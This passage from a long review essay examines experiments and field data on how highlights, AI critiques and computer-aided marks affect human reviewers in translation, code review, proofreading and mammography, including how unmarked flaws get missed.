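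No kind of highlight made translators faster in all three speed groups. After the main task, everyone corrected a few more documents without highlights, so the researchers could compare each translator's speed with and without them. On medical texts, two thirds of the translators were slower with highlights, and some took twice as long. On social media posts, two thirds were faster. The researchers suggest that a highlighted medical term may require a slow terminology check, whereas an awkward phrase in a post is quick to fix. Only two of the documents without highlights were medical, so these differences are uncertain.

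Sarti and colleagues also report that highlights made the Italian translators faster. Their statistical model of editing time seems to show the opposite, because its coefficients for highlights in Italian are positive.

### Separating real errors from prompted edits

Translators edited highlighted words more often than other words. They may have done so because the highlights were on real errors, or because they felt they should change whatever was highlighted. Sarti and colleagues separated these explanations by projecting the highlights onto the work of people who had never seen them:

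1. They calculated how much of the highlighted text, and how much of the other text, was edited by translators who saw the highlights.
2. They took the versions edited by translators without highlights and laid the same highlights over them.
3. They calculated the same two shares for these translators, who could only have been responding to problems they noticed themselves.
4. They compared the two sets of results to estimate how much the display had changed people's editing.

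The table shows the results for the consensus highlights. The paper gives the share of highlighted text that was edited and the ratio of that share to the share of other text that was edited. The last column is calculated from these two figures.

| | Highlighted text edited | Other text edited |
|---|---|---|
| Italian, highlights shown | 37% | 8% |
| Italian, no highlights shown | 18% | 3% |
| Dutch, highlights shown | 26% | 6% |
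| Dutch, no highlights shown | 28% | 11% |

Italian translators who saw the highlights edited 37% of the highlighted text, and those who didn't see them edited 18% of the same text. So about half of the editing would have happened anyway, and seeing the highlights seems to have prompted the other half. The highlights did mark real problems, since translators who never saw them still edited that text six times as much as the unhighlighted text (18% against 3%). For randomly placed highlights, the ratio was only 1.2.

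The Italian translators with highlights also edited more of the unhighlighted text, so the highlights may have made them more willing to edit in general. In Dutch, the highlights hardly changed how much highlighted text people edited, but those who saw them edited only about half as much of the unhighlighted text. They may have overlooked errors there, or they may have made fewer unnecessary changes.

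Sarti and colleagues suggest that cultural factors could explain the contrast between the languages. With three translators per condition, personal habits could explain it too. Projection assumes that the two groups would have edited alike without highlights, but people vary widely in how much they edit. Without highlights, the Italian translators changed 5% of the text and the Dutch translators changed 14%.

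### Planted errors and remaining errors

More editing doesn't necessarily make a translation better, so Sarti and colleagues planted 13 serious errors, such as wrong numbers and inverted meanings, in the translations into both languages. Translators without highlights corrected 44% of them. Those with consensus highlights corrected 63%, and those with either kind of automatic highlight corrected 60%. The gain of 16–20% reported in the paper is in percentage points. Translators with highlights corrected about 36 to 43% more of the planted errors than those without.

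This is some of the best evidence that a location alone can help people correct errors, but pointing at the errors may not explain the gain. The uncertainty highlights covered all the planted errors, while the XCOMET and consensus highlights covered only 62% and 65%, yet translators with uncertainty highlights did not correct the most. Perhaps highlights made translators more alert in general, or perhaps the test was too small to show the difference. Each condition had six translators and 13 errors, or 78 chances to correct one.

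One planted error removed the negation from the translation of "No significant differences were found." Both automatic methods highlighted the error in both languages, but only two of the six translators with uncertainty highlights corrected it, compared with three of the six with XCOMET highlights and three of the six without highlights. The altered sentence reads naturally, so a translator has to compare it with the English to see what is wrong. A comment pointing out the missing negation would probably have helped more than the highlight did.

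Other translators then marked the errors that remained in a sample of the texts. The figures are averages over the three translators in each condition:

| Version | Errors in Italian | Errors in Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected machine translation | 150 | 134 |
| Corrected without highlights | 98 | 101 |
| Corrected with consensus highlights | 44 | 120 |
| Corrected with XCOMET highlights | 99 | 134 |
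| Corrected with uncertainty highlights | 119 | 84 |

No kind of highlight reduced the remaining errors in both languages. Translations corrected with consensus highlights had fewer than half as many errors in Italian but more in Dutch. The Dutch translations corrected with XCOMET highlights had as many marked errors as the uncorrected ones, although 47 of these concerned readability, which is partly a matter of taste. The gain on planted errors therefore doesn't show that highlights improved the translations overall.

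Most translators found the highlights reasonably accurate but not useful, and didn't think the highlights had helped them find errors they would otherwise have missed. Several found them distracting, and some stopped relying on them after noticing errors that weren't highlighted. Results on the planted errors suggest that the highlights helped more than translators realized, at least with serious mistakes. Sarti and colleagues propose combining highlights with suggested edits, which would show translators why a passage was highlighted.

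### Good and bad highlights for crowd workers

In *Understanding the Impact of Text Highlighting in Crowdsourcing Tasks*, Ramírez, Baez and colleagues (2019) varied how often highlights were wrong. Their 1,337 online workers answered one of three questions about short texts: whether a research abstract involved older adults, whether it involved technology for online social interaction, or whether an Amazon review was about a book. The highlights marked passages that were supposed to help answer the question rather than errors in the text, so the experiment is about how people use highlighted passages, not how they find flaws.

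Other workers had chosen most of the highlighted passages, and two researchers judged whether each was useful. Four groups saw useful highlights on 0%, 33%, 66% or 100% of their documents. A fifth group saw the combined highlights of several workers, and a sixth saw no highlights.

Useful highlights saved time on some questions without reliably improving accuracy. For book reviews, median decision time was 15.6 seconds without highlights and 9.5 seconds when all highlights were useful, and median accuracy was 94% in both groups. For the question about older adults, median accuracy was 78% with useful highlights and 67% without, but the difference could be due to chance. Highlights didn't reliably save time on that question, perhaps because workers could scan the abstract for an age.

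On the question about online technology, the fastest workers were those who saw only useless highlights. Their median time was 18.5 seconds, compared with 32.5 seconds for workers who saw no highlights. Ramírez and colleagues think that these workers learned to ignore the highlights and looked elsewhere. But these workers were also less accurate than those whose highlights were all useful, so some may have followed bad highlights or rushed.

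A mixture of good and bad highlights could reduce accuracy more than consistently bad ones. On the book reviews, workers with useful highlights on only a third of the documents were less accurate than every other group, including those with none. Workers who sometimes get good highlights have a reason to keep following the highlights.

Misleading highlights may also have caused many wrong answers about online technology. Workers in the group with 33% useful highlights had an F1 score of 0.18 on documents with misleading highlights, while workers without highlights scored 0.72 across all documents. Some of this gap may be because the documents with misleading highlights were harder.

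Ramírez and colleagues then tested longer, more demanding tasks in which 83% of the highlights were useful. Highlights reduced the median decision time by 44% when each page had more documents, and by 34% when there were more pages. Median accuracy remained at 67%. When each page had more documents, 41% of workers assigned to see highlights took on the task, compared with 23% of those assigned to see none. The workers who persisted without highlights may have been more careful, which could explain some of the time difference.

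Automatic highlights did worse. Three algorithms available in 2019 produced useful highlights for only 18 to 62% of documents, depending on the algorithm and the question. Workers' combined answers had a lower F1 score with highlights from any of these algorithms than without highlights. Current language models would probably choose better passages, but a developer should check this before showing the highlights to raters. In the first experiment, the clearest time savings came when at least 66% of documents had useful highlights.

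### Highlights on code

Passages that an AI system is uncertain about are easy to highlight, but they may not contain errors. Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, asked 30 programmers to each correct three short AI-written programs: one without highlights, one with highlights on the text that the AI had been least likely to generate, and one with highlights on the text that other programmers had usually edited.

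| Highlights | Average time | Tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.3 min | 38% |
| On text the AI was unlikely to generate | 9.6 min | 30% |
| On text that others had edited | 8.6 min | 50% |

Programmers worked faster with highlights based on earlier edits than with highlights based on the AI's probabilities. Compared with no highlights, the edit-based highlights saved a small amount of time, and the difference was only marginally significant, although a ten-minute limit may have hidden part of it. The differences in the number of tests passed could be due to chance.

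The AI's probabilities are low wherever it has many acceptable choices, such as variable names, so many of these highlights were on correct code. The highlights based on earlier edits were unusually good because they came from people who had corrected the same programs, whereas a real critic would have to predict the errors. Participants also wanted the tool to explain why it had highlighted something, so that they could diagnose the bug.

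With highlights based on earlier edits, programmers changed 65% of the highlighted code and 13% of the rest. Without highlights, they changed 21% of all the code. That 21% includes the parts most in need of correction, so the lower 13% doesn't show that highlights made people neglect the remaining code. Sarti and colleagues' method, which marks the same passages in the work of people who hadn't seen the highlights, would allow a comparison of the same code.

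### Highlights that make wrong answers convincing

In *HoT*, Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025) measured how well people detect wrong answers when highlights mark the supporting facts. They prompted language models to tag the facts in a question and the places in the answer that used them. Sixty-three students then judged whether answers to arithmetic and reading questions were correct, with at most two minutes for each. One group saw the tagged facts as coloured highlights, and the other saw the same answers without highlights.

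| | With highlights | Without highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Average time | 47.3 s | 62.4 s |
| Correct answers recognized | 84.5% | 78.8% |
| Wrong answers recognized | 54.8% | 72.2% |

Highlights saved 15 seconds per answer, but people caught far fewer wrong answers with them. Individuals varied widely, so the gain of about 6 points on correct answers could easily be due to chance. Chance is a less likely explanation for the loss of 17 points on wrong answers.

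If these averages are right, highlights improve overall accuracy only when more than about 75% of the answers are correct. When 90% are correct, people would judge 81.5% of answers accurately with highlights and 78.2% without. But with highlights they would still miss more of the wrong answers, which raters most need to find. A display can therefore look helpful when measured by overall accuracy even if it leads people to miss more errors.

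Highlights on supporting facts mean something different from highlights on suspected errors, so these figures don't transfer directly to critiques. They could matter when a critic highlights evidence for its claim, because a highlighted source sentence might make a false critique look better supported even if the sentence doesn't show that the output is wrong.

### What location buys and what a comment adds

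Highlights without comments mainly save time, provided that most of them are useful and the person can quickly see what to do. They can reduce accuracy when people trust misleading highlights or take a highlight as a sign that an answer is well supported. Results from the test with planted translation errors suggest that highlights can also help people correct serious mistakes, but the only evidence for this is the 13 errors in that test.

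Adding an explanation seems to help people target their checks better. In *U-Lens* (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 18 people reviewed long AI-written answers that each contained some false statements, and had to choose five items to verify in each answer. One interface labelled every sentence as having low, medium or high support. The other highlighted more specific passages, explained what might be wrong with each, ranked them and suggested how to check them. Everyone used both interfaces, on different answers.

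People finished in an average of 22.3 minutes with explanations and 28.8 minutes with labels. With explanations, they wasted an average of 0.13 of their five checks on passages without errors, compared with 1.75 with labels. Their judgments were correct 72.5% of the time with explanations and 62.5% with labels, but this difference was not statistically significant.

Seventeen of the 18 participants said the explanations helped them see what was at issue in a passage. One participant had expected to find nothing wrong with a sentence but became suspicious after reading the explanation. But the ranking and the smaller passages may account for much of the saved effort, since Mei and colleagues changed these at the same time as they added explanations. Testing what the explanations add would require showing two groups the same highlighted passages in the same order, with explanations for only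 one group.

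## Experiments on flaws that the marks leave out

Experiments in code review, proofreading and radiology provide evidence on whether marking some flaws makes people miss others. None included a list without locations, so the evidence is direct for the risk of marking locations but only indirect for whether a list would be safer.

### Code reviews that begin with AI comments

Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, asked 29 developers to review Java or Python programs of 75 to 528 lines. The researchers had planted 48 flaws in the programs, including duplicated code, misleading documentation and logic errors. Most developers reviewed two or three programs, each under a different condition. They started with no review, a review by ChatGPT (GPT-4), or a review that pointed out every planted flaw. The researchers wrote this last review themselves, had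 ChatGPT rephrase it, and presented it as automatically generated.

The editor tied each comment to a range of code, and developers could keep, change or delete the comment. The experiment therefore combined anchoring with pre-filling.

| | From scratch | From ChatGPT's review | From the complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issues supplied, average | none | 8.8 | 4.0 |
| Supplied issues kept, average | none | 7.1 | 4.0 |
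| Issues in the final review, average | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Planted flaws found | 50% (median) | 50% (median) | usually 100% |
| Different lines that all reviewers together commented on | 484 | 371 | 407 |
| Median time | 37 min | 42 min | 50 min |

Developers who started from ChatGPT's review found no more of the planted flaws than those who started from scratch, although the review already pointed out 42% of them on average. If they kept all of its comments about planted flaws, they found only another 8% of the planted flaws themselves, or about one in seven of those ChatGPT had missed. Unaided developers would have found as few of the flaws ChatGPT missed only if they had found every flaw it flagged. That seems unlikely, so the AI comments probably made developers miss some flaws.

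This calculation is rough because it combines medians with averages. The right comparison would use how often unaided developers found the particular flaws ChatGPT had missed, but Tufano and colleagues didn't report that. Their estimate of the overall effect is also too imprecise to rule out ChatGPT's review halving or doubling the odds of finding a given flaw.

Most of the extra issues in the longer reviews were minor. Two other developers rated severity from 1 to 3. The planted flaws averaged 2.2, compared with 1.8 for additional issues found by unaided developers and 1.6 for additional issues from ChatGPT. In one typical comment, ChatGPT suggested that a fairly clear method might benefit from more explanation. It missed a serious bug in a program that was supposed to convert numbers to hexadecimal but used base 8 instead of base 16.

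Tufano and colleagues conclude that developers concentrated on the places the supplied review pointed to. They base this on the number of different lines that received comments. Each assisted review covered about as many lines as an unaided one, but different developers' reviews overlapped more. Some of that overlap arises simply because developers who keep the same supplied comments are commenting on the same lines. The comments also don't show which code developers read. Developers with the complete review added more than five issues of their own, so they hadn't stopped looking for problems.

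*Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026) overstates the experiment's results when it calls AI reviews "counterproductive" as a starting point on the grounds that they make reviewers focus only on the places flagged. Developers with ChatGPT's review found as many planted flaws as the others and more minor ones. They took longer, but the difference could be due to chance.

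### One comment from another reviewer

A single comment seems to do less harm. In *Primers or Reminders*, Spadini, Çalikli and Bacchelli (2020) had 85 developers each review one of two code changes online. The researchers put three bugs into each change, two of one type and one of another. They randomly showed each developer either no comments or one comment, supposedly from an earlier reviewer, that pointed out one of the two bugs of the same type.

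One type of bug crashed the program when a value was missing, and the other made it return a wrong result. In the first code change, the missing value was an input to the function. Reviewers rarely check for this because they expect the code that calls the function to supply it.

| Comment was about | Bug without a comment | Found by those who saw the comment | Found by those who saw no comment |
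|---|---|---|---|
| Missing input | Another missing input | 13 of 21 | 2 of 17 |
| Missing input | Wrong result | 14 of 21 | 14 of 17 |
| Wrong result | Another wrong result | 10 of 22 | 8 of 25 |
| Wrong result | Missing value | 13 of 22 | 16 of 25 |

A comment about a missing input made developers far more likely to find the other missing input. A critique can therefore help raters find an unflagged flaw if it reminds them of a kind of problem they wouldn't otherwise consider. The comment about a wrong result had no reliable effect on whether developers found the similar bug, probably because they were already looking for that kind of mistake.

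On bugs of the other type, developers who saw a comment did slightly worse in both code changes. Across the two changes, 63% of them found the bug, compared with 71% of those who saw no comment. Spadini and colleagues regard the differences as negligible and see no reason to hide earlier comments from reviewers. But with so few participants, the results can't rule out a drop of more than 25 percentage points in the share who find the bug.

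The comment came from a supposed colleague and covered one bug, so developers had little reason to think someone had already checked the rest of the code. The researchers also asked the developers to find as many defects as they could. ChatGPT's reviews in the other experiment contained about nine issues and looked complete, which could explain why they seem to have done more harm.

### Errors without a wavy line

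Spelling and grammar checkers mark errors in the text itself, so they are closer to highlights than most systems in this section. In an experiment with Microsoft Word 2003, 65 university students edited a business letter, 37 with the checker on and 28 with it off. The letter contained five errors that Word flagged, five that it missed, and five correct passages that it flagged as wrong. One of the missed errors was "role-out" for "roll-out".

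The researchers divided the students by their scores on the verbal part of a university admissions test. With the checker off, the stronger students found many more of the errors that Word misses than the weaker students did. With the checker on, the stronger students left about twice as many of those errors in the letter and did no better than the weaker students. The checker helped the weaker students most with correctly flagged errors, bringing them up to the stronger students' level. Both groups damaged correct text by following false flags.

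The stronger students therefore gained little from the checker and lost their advantage on the errors it missed. They had little reason to trust unmarked text, because Word 2003 had detected only six of the 20 most common grammar errors in an earlier test. The exact size of the loss is uncertain because the experiment used a single letter with only five errors of each kind. It also didn't record reading time or eye movements, so it can't show whether students skimmed the unmarked text or read it and assumed it was correct.

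### Cancers that the software missed

Radiologists were using software that marks suspicious places on mammograms long before current AI systems. In *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) studied what happens when such software misses a cancer. They followed up a British trial in which the marks had no significant effect on overall accuracy. That trial included few cancers that the software had missed, so they assembled a new set of 60 cases, half of them with cancer. The software had correctly marked 10 of the 30 cancers, marked only the wrong places in 11 cases, and marked nothing in the other nine.

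Twenty professionals who had taken part in the trial judged these cases with the marks. The results were so poor that the researchers asked 19 other professionals to judge the same cases without the marks. The table shows how often each group correctly recalled a woman for further tests or correctly decided not to.

| Case | With marks | Without marks |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer, correctly marked | 81% | 90% |
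| Cancer, only the wrong places marked | 53% | 66% |
| Cancer, nothing marked | 21% | 46% |
| No cancer, something marked | 92% | 87% |
| No cancer, nothing marked | 94% | 88% |

Six of the cancers were probably invisible on the images. Excluding these, professionals who saw the software's marks recalled 33% of the women whose cancer had no mark, compared with 54% for professionals who did not see the marks. When the software had marked only the wrong places, the figures were 55% with the marks and 67% without them.

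The marks probably didn't cause the whole difference, because the researchers could not assign people to the two groups at random. The people who saw marks also did 9 points worse on correctly marked cancers, where the software should have helped them if it had any effect. This suggests that they were less inclined to recall women in general. Subtracting those 9 points leaves a loss of about 12 points on visible cancers without a mark and 3 points on those with marks only in the wrong places. The loss on unmarked cancers is still substantial, but it comes from only five visible cancers.

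A decision to recall also counted as correct even if the reader had noticed the wrong part of the image. Among the women whom nobody recalled with the marks, two had cancers that expert judges considered almost impossible to detect. Of the 19 professionals without marks, six recalled one of these women and four recalled the other, perhaps because of something else in the image. The figures therefore measure caution as well as the ability to find a cancer.

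Some users of the software didn't notice how poorly it was performing. Of the ten who returned a questionnaire, four thought it had missed the same proportion of cancers as in the trial, and five found the marks more useful than before because fewer were distracting. In the trial's three sets of cases, only one or two of the unmarked cases had been cancers, compared with nine of the 27 unmarked cases in the new set. Raters could be misled in the same way if a critic that performs well on one kind of output misses more flaws on another.

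### Looking before the marks appear

If marks bias people from the start, hiding them until people have looked for themselves should help. Kunar (2022), in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, tested this with 20 volunteers without medical training. They learned to recognize cancers that she had inserted into healthy mammograms, then judged 1,000 images under each of two conditions. In one, any red boxes from the software appeared with the image. In the other, participants first answered without boxes, then saw the image again with any boxes and could change their answer.

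One image in ten contained a cancer. The software correctly boxed 60% of the cancers, boxed the wrong place for 20%, and showed nothing for the other 20%. Participants missed 21% of the cancers when they looked at the image before seeing the boxes and 29% when the boxes appeared immediately. False alarms didn't differ reliably between the two conditions.

But the overall improvement came from images where the box was in the wrong place. When the software marked nothing, participants missed about as many cancers in both conditions. When the box was correct, they did slightly worse, missing 11% of the boxed cancers instead of 6%. Kunar suggests that people stuck to their first answer even when the box was right.

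The gain from looking first may also be smaller than it appears. Participants only had to say whether an image contained a cancer, so someone who overlooked the real cancer but believed a misplaced box would be scored as correct. They spent an average of only half a second on the second look, which isn't long enough for a thorough new search. Kunar recommends that future experiments ask people to click on the cancer.

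In another experiment, participants could choose whether to see the boxes after giving an answer. They chose to see them for only 34% of images. Making the boxes optional instead of showing them immediately reduced false alarms from 30% to 17% but increased missed cancers from 26% to 32%. Raters could similarly miss more flaws if critiques were hidden behind an optional button that they seldom used. The experiments compared ways of presenting marks but had no condition without software, so they can't show whether any of these ways is better than working unaided.

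US regulators require radiologists to examine an image before seeing the software's marks. The professionals in the British studies were also told to look at the films first, but the sheet with the marks was available from the start. As Strigini and colleagues feared, such an instruction may do little unless the software enforces it.

### Why people miss unmarked flaws

People who see marks might miss other flaws because they look at less of the output, assume that unmarked text has no flaws, or stop searching after finding a few. These explanations have different consequences for critiques.

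The best evidence that people look at less comes from eye tracking. Kunar reports that Du-Crow and colleagues found people covered less of an image on their first look when they knew the software's marks would follow than when they had no software. They seem to have searched less because they expected help, since the marks weren't yet on the screen to draw their eyes away from the rest of the image. Kunar also cites eye-movement studies by Drew and colleagues, and by Russell and herself, as evidence that people rely too much on marks.

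People may not realize that they have skipped something. *Simple eye-movement feedback during visual search is not helpful* describes earlier research in which people remembered poorly where they had already looked. It also reports that a simple display of people's eye movements didn't help them search. A tool that shows raters which paragraphs they have scrolled past might therefore do little to make them search more thoroughly.

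Other evidence suggests that people see a flaw but judge it less serious because the software hasn't marked it. *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* reports an experiment in which people more often mistook a cancer for a harmless mass when the software had marked the wrong place. They had found the mass, so the error was in how they judged it. The same laboratory saw this in some of its other experiments but not all. The paper's title also indicates that emphasizing that the software can be wrong improved detection.

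The results from mammograms fit this explanation too. In the studies by Alberdi and colleagues, the loss was larger for cancers in unmarked images than for cancers in images with marks in the wrong places. If marks did harm mainly by drawing people's eyes away, the loss should have been larger in the images with misplaced marks. People with the software were also more often right about healthy women whose images had no marks. Treating an unmarked image as probably healthy would produce both results, although a generally more cautious comparison group could explain some of the difference.

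Alberdi and colleagues also reanalysed the original trial, in which the same professionals had judged each case with and without the software. Professionals who were unsure about a healthy woman without the software tended to move towards the correct decision with it. The researchers think the lack of a mark reassured them. However, some of this change would occur even if the software had no effect, because people who were unsure about a case once are likely to be more certain when they judge it again.

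It is reasonable to take some reassurance from the lack of a mark. In Kunar's experiments, 10% of all images contained a cancer, compared with about 3% of the images without a box (20 of 695).

The experiments in this section give the least support to the idea that people stop looking after they find something. Spadini and colleagues found no significant evidence that developers who had found one bug were less likely to find a second. Developers who started from an AI review also didn't finish sooner. And when a radiologist misses the only cancer in an unmarked image, no earlier find could have ended the search. Early stopping may still matter under time pressure, as in Hollingworth and colleagues' experiment with hidden faces.

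People can also stop searching early without having found anything. *Cue relevance drives early quitting in visual search* (Moher, Delos Reyes and Drew, 2024) links early stopping to whether a visual cue is relevant to the search. Irrelevant decoration in the margin should therefore do less harm than highlights that usually point to real flaws, and a more accurate critic could encourage raters to stop sooner.

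### Why translation raters noticed planted errors

Zouhar and colleagues' experiment with translation raters seems to contradict these findings. Raters who saw AI marks were more likely than unaided raters to highlight a planted error that the AI had not marked, but less likely to lower the score.

One possible reason is that the texts were short. A segment averaged 18 words, so raters could hardly avoid reading the unmarked part, whereas a program of several hundred lines gives people much more to skip. But length can't be the whole explanation, because students missed unflagged errors in an ordinary business letter.

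The planted errors were also random words, which people could recognize as wrong without an AI system's help. It is harder to judge "role-out", which looks almost right, or a faint shadow on a mammogram, which may or may not be cancer. People have more reason to consult the software in doubtful cases, so the lack of a mark can influence them more. This seems the most likely explanation, but no experiment has compared obvious and subtle unmarked errors in the same translations.

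Greater skill doesn't seem to be what protected the translation raters. They were bilingual speakers, whereas the developers had an average of 11 years' programming experience and the mammogram readers were professionals. In the Word experiment, the students with better verbal skills lost the most. But experts don't always search less, since the expert translators studied by Riley and colleagues added about two errors for every one the AI had marked.

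The effect of skill may depend on the difficulty of the case. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *CARS report CAD prompts range of behaviors in readers*, a reanalysis of the British mammography trial found that the software helped with some combinations of reader ability and case difficulty and did harm with others. This possibility led Gadala, Strigini and Ayton (2021) to investigate whether such tools should mark more or fewer places depending on the user and the task. An AI critic could likewise vary the number of critiques it shows raters depending on what they usually miss.

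Having to give a score might also help raters notice unmarked flaws. Translation raters must score every segment, including those without marks, while a code reviewer can skip a function without recording an opinion. But the professionals in the mammography studies also had to make a decision about every woman, and they still missed more of the unmarked cancers. If a required judgment helps, it may have to cover a piece of the output small enough that the rater must read it closely to judge it. Developers could test this by asking for a score on each paragraph of a long report.

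Raters who know that project managers plant errors to check their attention have another reason to read everything. None of these experiments compared people who expected such checks with people who didn't. However, the translation raters became more suspicious of the AI's marks after a document with planted errors, which suggests that checks can change behaviour at least for a while.

### Whether a separate list would avoid the loss

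A separate list would probably remove only part of the problem. It has no highlights to draw attention, but raters could still expect the critic to have found the important flaws and treat anything not listed as correct. Eye-tracking evidence indicates that people search less even before any marks appear, which suggests that this expectation matters in either format.

In the studies by Alberdi and colleagues, the software's marks were only partly anchored to the films. The professionals examined the original films on a light box, but the marks appeared on a separate paper copy, so to use a mark they had to find the same place on the film. The apparent loss on unmarked cancers therefore occurred even though nothing on the films was highlighted.

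A list that gives line numbers or quotes sentences resembles that paper copy. Developers who receive ten comments with line numbers may go from one to the next and skip the code in between, as they could with comments in the margin. Leaving out the locations would discourage this, but developers would take longer to find each passage.

The content of a critique can steer raters even without a location. In the experiment by Spadini and colleagues, the comment about a missing input made developers look for similar bugs elsewhere, and a list item with the same words should too. The wording of a verdict can also matter. According to its full title, *The message matters* found that changes to a computer's yes-or-no recommendation affected how well people detected cancer.

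Tufano and colleagues recommend showing developers an AI review only after they have finished their own. This is possible with either format. The delay would keep the AI's comments from influencing the first reading, but it wouldn't save time, and raters who know the comments are coming may still read less carefully.

The choice of format matters least when the critic finds nothing, because both a text without highlights and an empty list suggest to the rater that the output is sound. In the mammography studies, the largest losses occurred on images where the software had marked nothing.

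## Field evidence from code review and grading

Software companies have tried both formats with working developers, who have deadlines and can often ignore a warning. They began years before AI critics, with static analysis tools, which look for likely bugs in code without running it. Facebook and Google first gave developers lists of these tools' warnings and later posted the warnings as comments in code review. Developers responded better to the comments, but the companies changed several other things at the same time.

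### From lists to review comments

Distefano and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook*, describe two ways of using a tool called Infer. At first, Infer checked all the code of Facebook's Android app every night and produced a list of issues. The Infer team manually assigned 20 to 30 of these to the developers who seemed best able to fix them. The developers fixed almost none, although the team thought that fewer than 20% of the warnings were false. The team then had Infer check each code change when a developer submitted it for review and post its warnings as comments in the review. Developers then fixed over 70% of the warnings.

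The difference is too large to be due to chance, even with so few assigned issues. But the list probably included locations, since Infer's warnings normally name a file and a line. Developers who received an assigned issue would have known where to look, so difficulty finding the passage probably wasn't what stopped them.

Google had a similar start with FindBugs, a tool for Java code. *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* (Sadowski et al., 2018) reports that the company began in 2006 with a central dashboard of warnings, which developers seldom used. In May 2009, hundreds of engineers spent a week on the warnings. They reviewed 3,954, filed bug reports for 1,746 and fixed only 640, or 16% of those reviewed. Many of the warnings were about real bugs that weren't important enough to fix.

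Google then posted FindBugs warnings as comments in code review, but dropped this system when it replaced its review tool in 2011. Placing the warnings in code review was not enough to make the system succeed, because developers had lost trust in it after too many unhelpful warnings, and individual settings meant that people saw different results for the same code.

A later system, Tricorder, also puts warnings in code review, but Google only allows checks whose warnings developers find worth acting on at least 90% of the time. By January 2018, reviewers were clicking "Please fix" on more than 5,000 warnings a day, and developers clicked "Not useful" about 250 times a day. These clicks don't show what share of warnings developers fixed, because a warning may get neither click. We therefore can't compare Google's 16% with a fix rate for its review comments, such as the 70% at Facebook.

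### What else changed

The timing of the warnings changed. Facebook's developers explained that a warning about old code forced them to put aside their current problem and remember another one, while during review they already had the relevant code in mind. Facebook's *Fix Fast* (2021) reports that fixing a defect can take minutes if developers learn of it while writing the code, hours if they learn of it during review, and days after release.

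The warnings also reached different people. With the nightly list, somebody had to guess who should deal with each issue, and the person who had caused it might have left the company. A review comment goes to the developer who has just written the code. Google likewise shows results to the relevant engineers so nobody has to pass them on.

The warnings also differed, because in code review Infer normally reports only issues that the new change introduces. Testing and use have usually already exposed the serious bugs in old code, so the remaining warnings matter less. In a survey at Google, developers considered 74% of the issues flagged while they were building a program to be real problems, compared with 21% of those found in code already in the shared codebase. Developers would probably fix more of the new issues even if they received them in a list.

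Finally, a review comment is harder to ignore than a dashboard. Reviewers at Google usually withhold approval until the developer has dealt with every comment, including the automatic ones. Developers faced no similar consequence for not opening the dashboard.

Raters would gain much less from a move to comments than Facebook's developers did. A rater with a critique list beside the output is already working on that output and is the right person to judge it, so the list doesn't have the main drawbacks of Facebook's nightly one. Neither company reports a closer test, which would send the developer who wrote each code change the same new warnings at the same moment, either as a list or as comments on the lines.

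Lists are still useful for some jobs. Facebook's security engineers can search and filter all the warnings from another tool, Zoncolan, to find every instance of one kind of bug.

### AI comments on lines, files and whole changes

The closest field comparison for AI critiques comes from GitHub, where developers propose code changes as "pull requests" for others to review. In *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?*, Sun, Kuang and colleagues (2025) studied 16 add-ons that use language models to review pull requests. Some attach each comment to particular lines. Others write one comment per file, which the developer must match to the code, or one general comment on the whole pull request.

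Four add-ons had enough comments for a full analysis. Sun and colleagues used language models to judge whether later changes to the same file implemented at least one of a comment's suggestions. On 150 comments that people had also judged, the models were right about 91% of the time.

The last two columns of the table leave out comments that made no specific suggestion or had an unclear outcome. Some figures in those columns are calculated from the paper's results.

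| Reviewer | Where comments appear | Acted on, all comments | Acted on, specific suggestions | Acted on, specific suggestions from GPT-4 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeRabbit's ai-pr-reviewer | On particular lines | 19.2% | 25.7% | 25.8% |
| ai-codereviewer | On particular lines | 6.5% | 7.1% | 7.1% |
| ChatGPT-CodeReview | After each file's changes | 4.2% | 7.1% | 16.4% |
| code-review-gpt | In a general comment on several files | 0.9% | 1.1% | 1.1% |
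| People | On particular lines | 60.0% | 79% | n/a |

Sun and colleagues conclude that comments on particular lines work better, but most of the advantage comes from CodeRabbit's tool. When only specific suggestions count, ai-codereviewer, which also comments on particular lines, did no better than ChatGPT-CodeReview, which comments on whole files. It did worse when both used GPT-4 models. CodeRabbit's tool also had instructions of more than 400 words telling the model to avoid generalities, whereas ChatGPT-CodeReview by default asked for a review in a sentence or two. The tools also ran on different projects.

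The evidence against general comments is more consistent. About 80% of code-review-gpt's comments contained a specific suggestion, but authors acted on almost none of them. Sun and colleagues also read 30 general comments from three other add-ons. Authors had followed only one of these, in part, and it included the exact code to use.

Developers may respond even to general comments when they have asked for them. They acted on 4 of the 18 specific comments that code-review-gpt wrote on request, compared with about 3 of the 602 it posted automatically. Eighteen comments is a very small sample, but the difference suggests that some developers ignored the automatic reviews altogether. An experiment with paid raters wouldn't reproduce that behavior.

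Authors also acted more often on comments that included code. They acted on 23.2% of specific AI comments that were more than half code, and on 4.2% of those with no code. This complicates the comparison of formats, because GitHub lets authors apply a suggested edit directly if the comment is attached to the lines it would replace. Comments attached to lines may therefore lead to more changes both because they show where the problem is and because they make it easier to fix.

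### Resolved, ignored and rejected comments

Newer AI reviewers seem to do much better, but researchers measured their success differently. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) examined 54,713 comments by three AI reviewers in 341 projects. Developers marked 72.9% of Copilot's comments as resolved, 67.2% of Cursor's and 54.8% of Codex's. All the comments were attached to code, so the study provides no comparison with separate lists. The paper gives inconsistent dates for the pull requests, so it is unclear how recent the comments are.

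A developer can mark a comment as resolved without changing any code, so these figures can't be compared with the 19.2% for CodeRabbit's tool. An unresolved comment wasn't necessarily rejected. More than nine in ten of the 15,652 unresolved comments received no reply. Cynthia and colleagues read 470 of the discussions that did follow. In 114 of them, the developer had accepted the comment but hadn't marked it as resolved. In 112, the developer explained that the code was intentional, and in 67, they explained that the AI was wrong. Developers therefore explicitly rejected far fewer comments than they left unanswered, and the lack of a reply doesn't show whether anybody read the comment.

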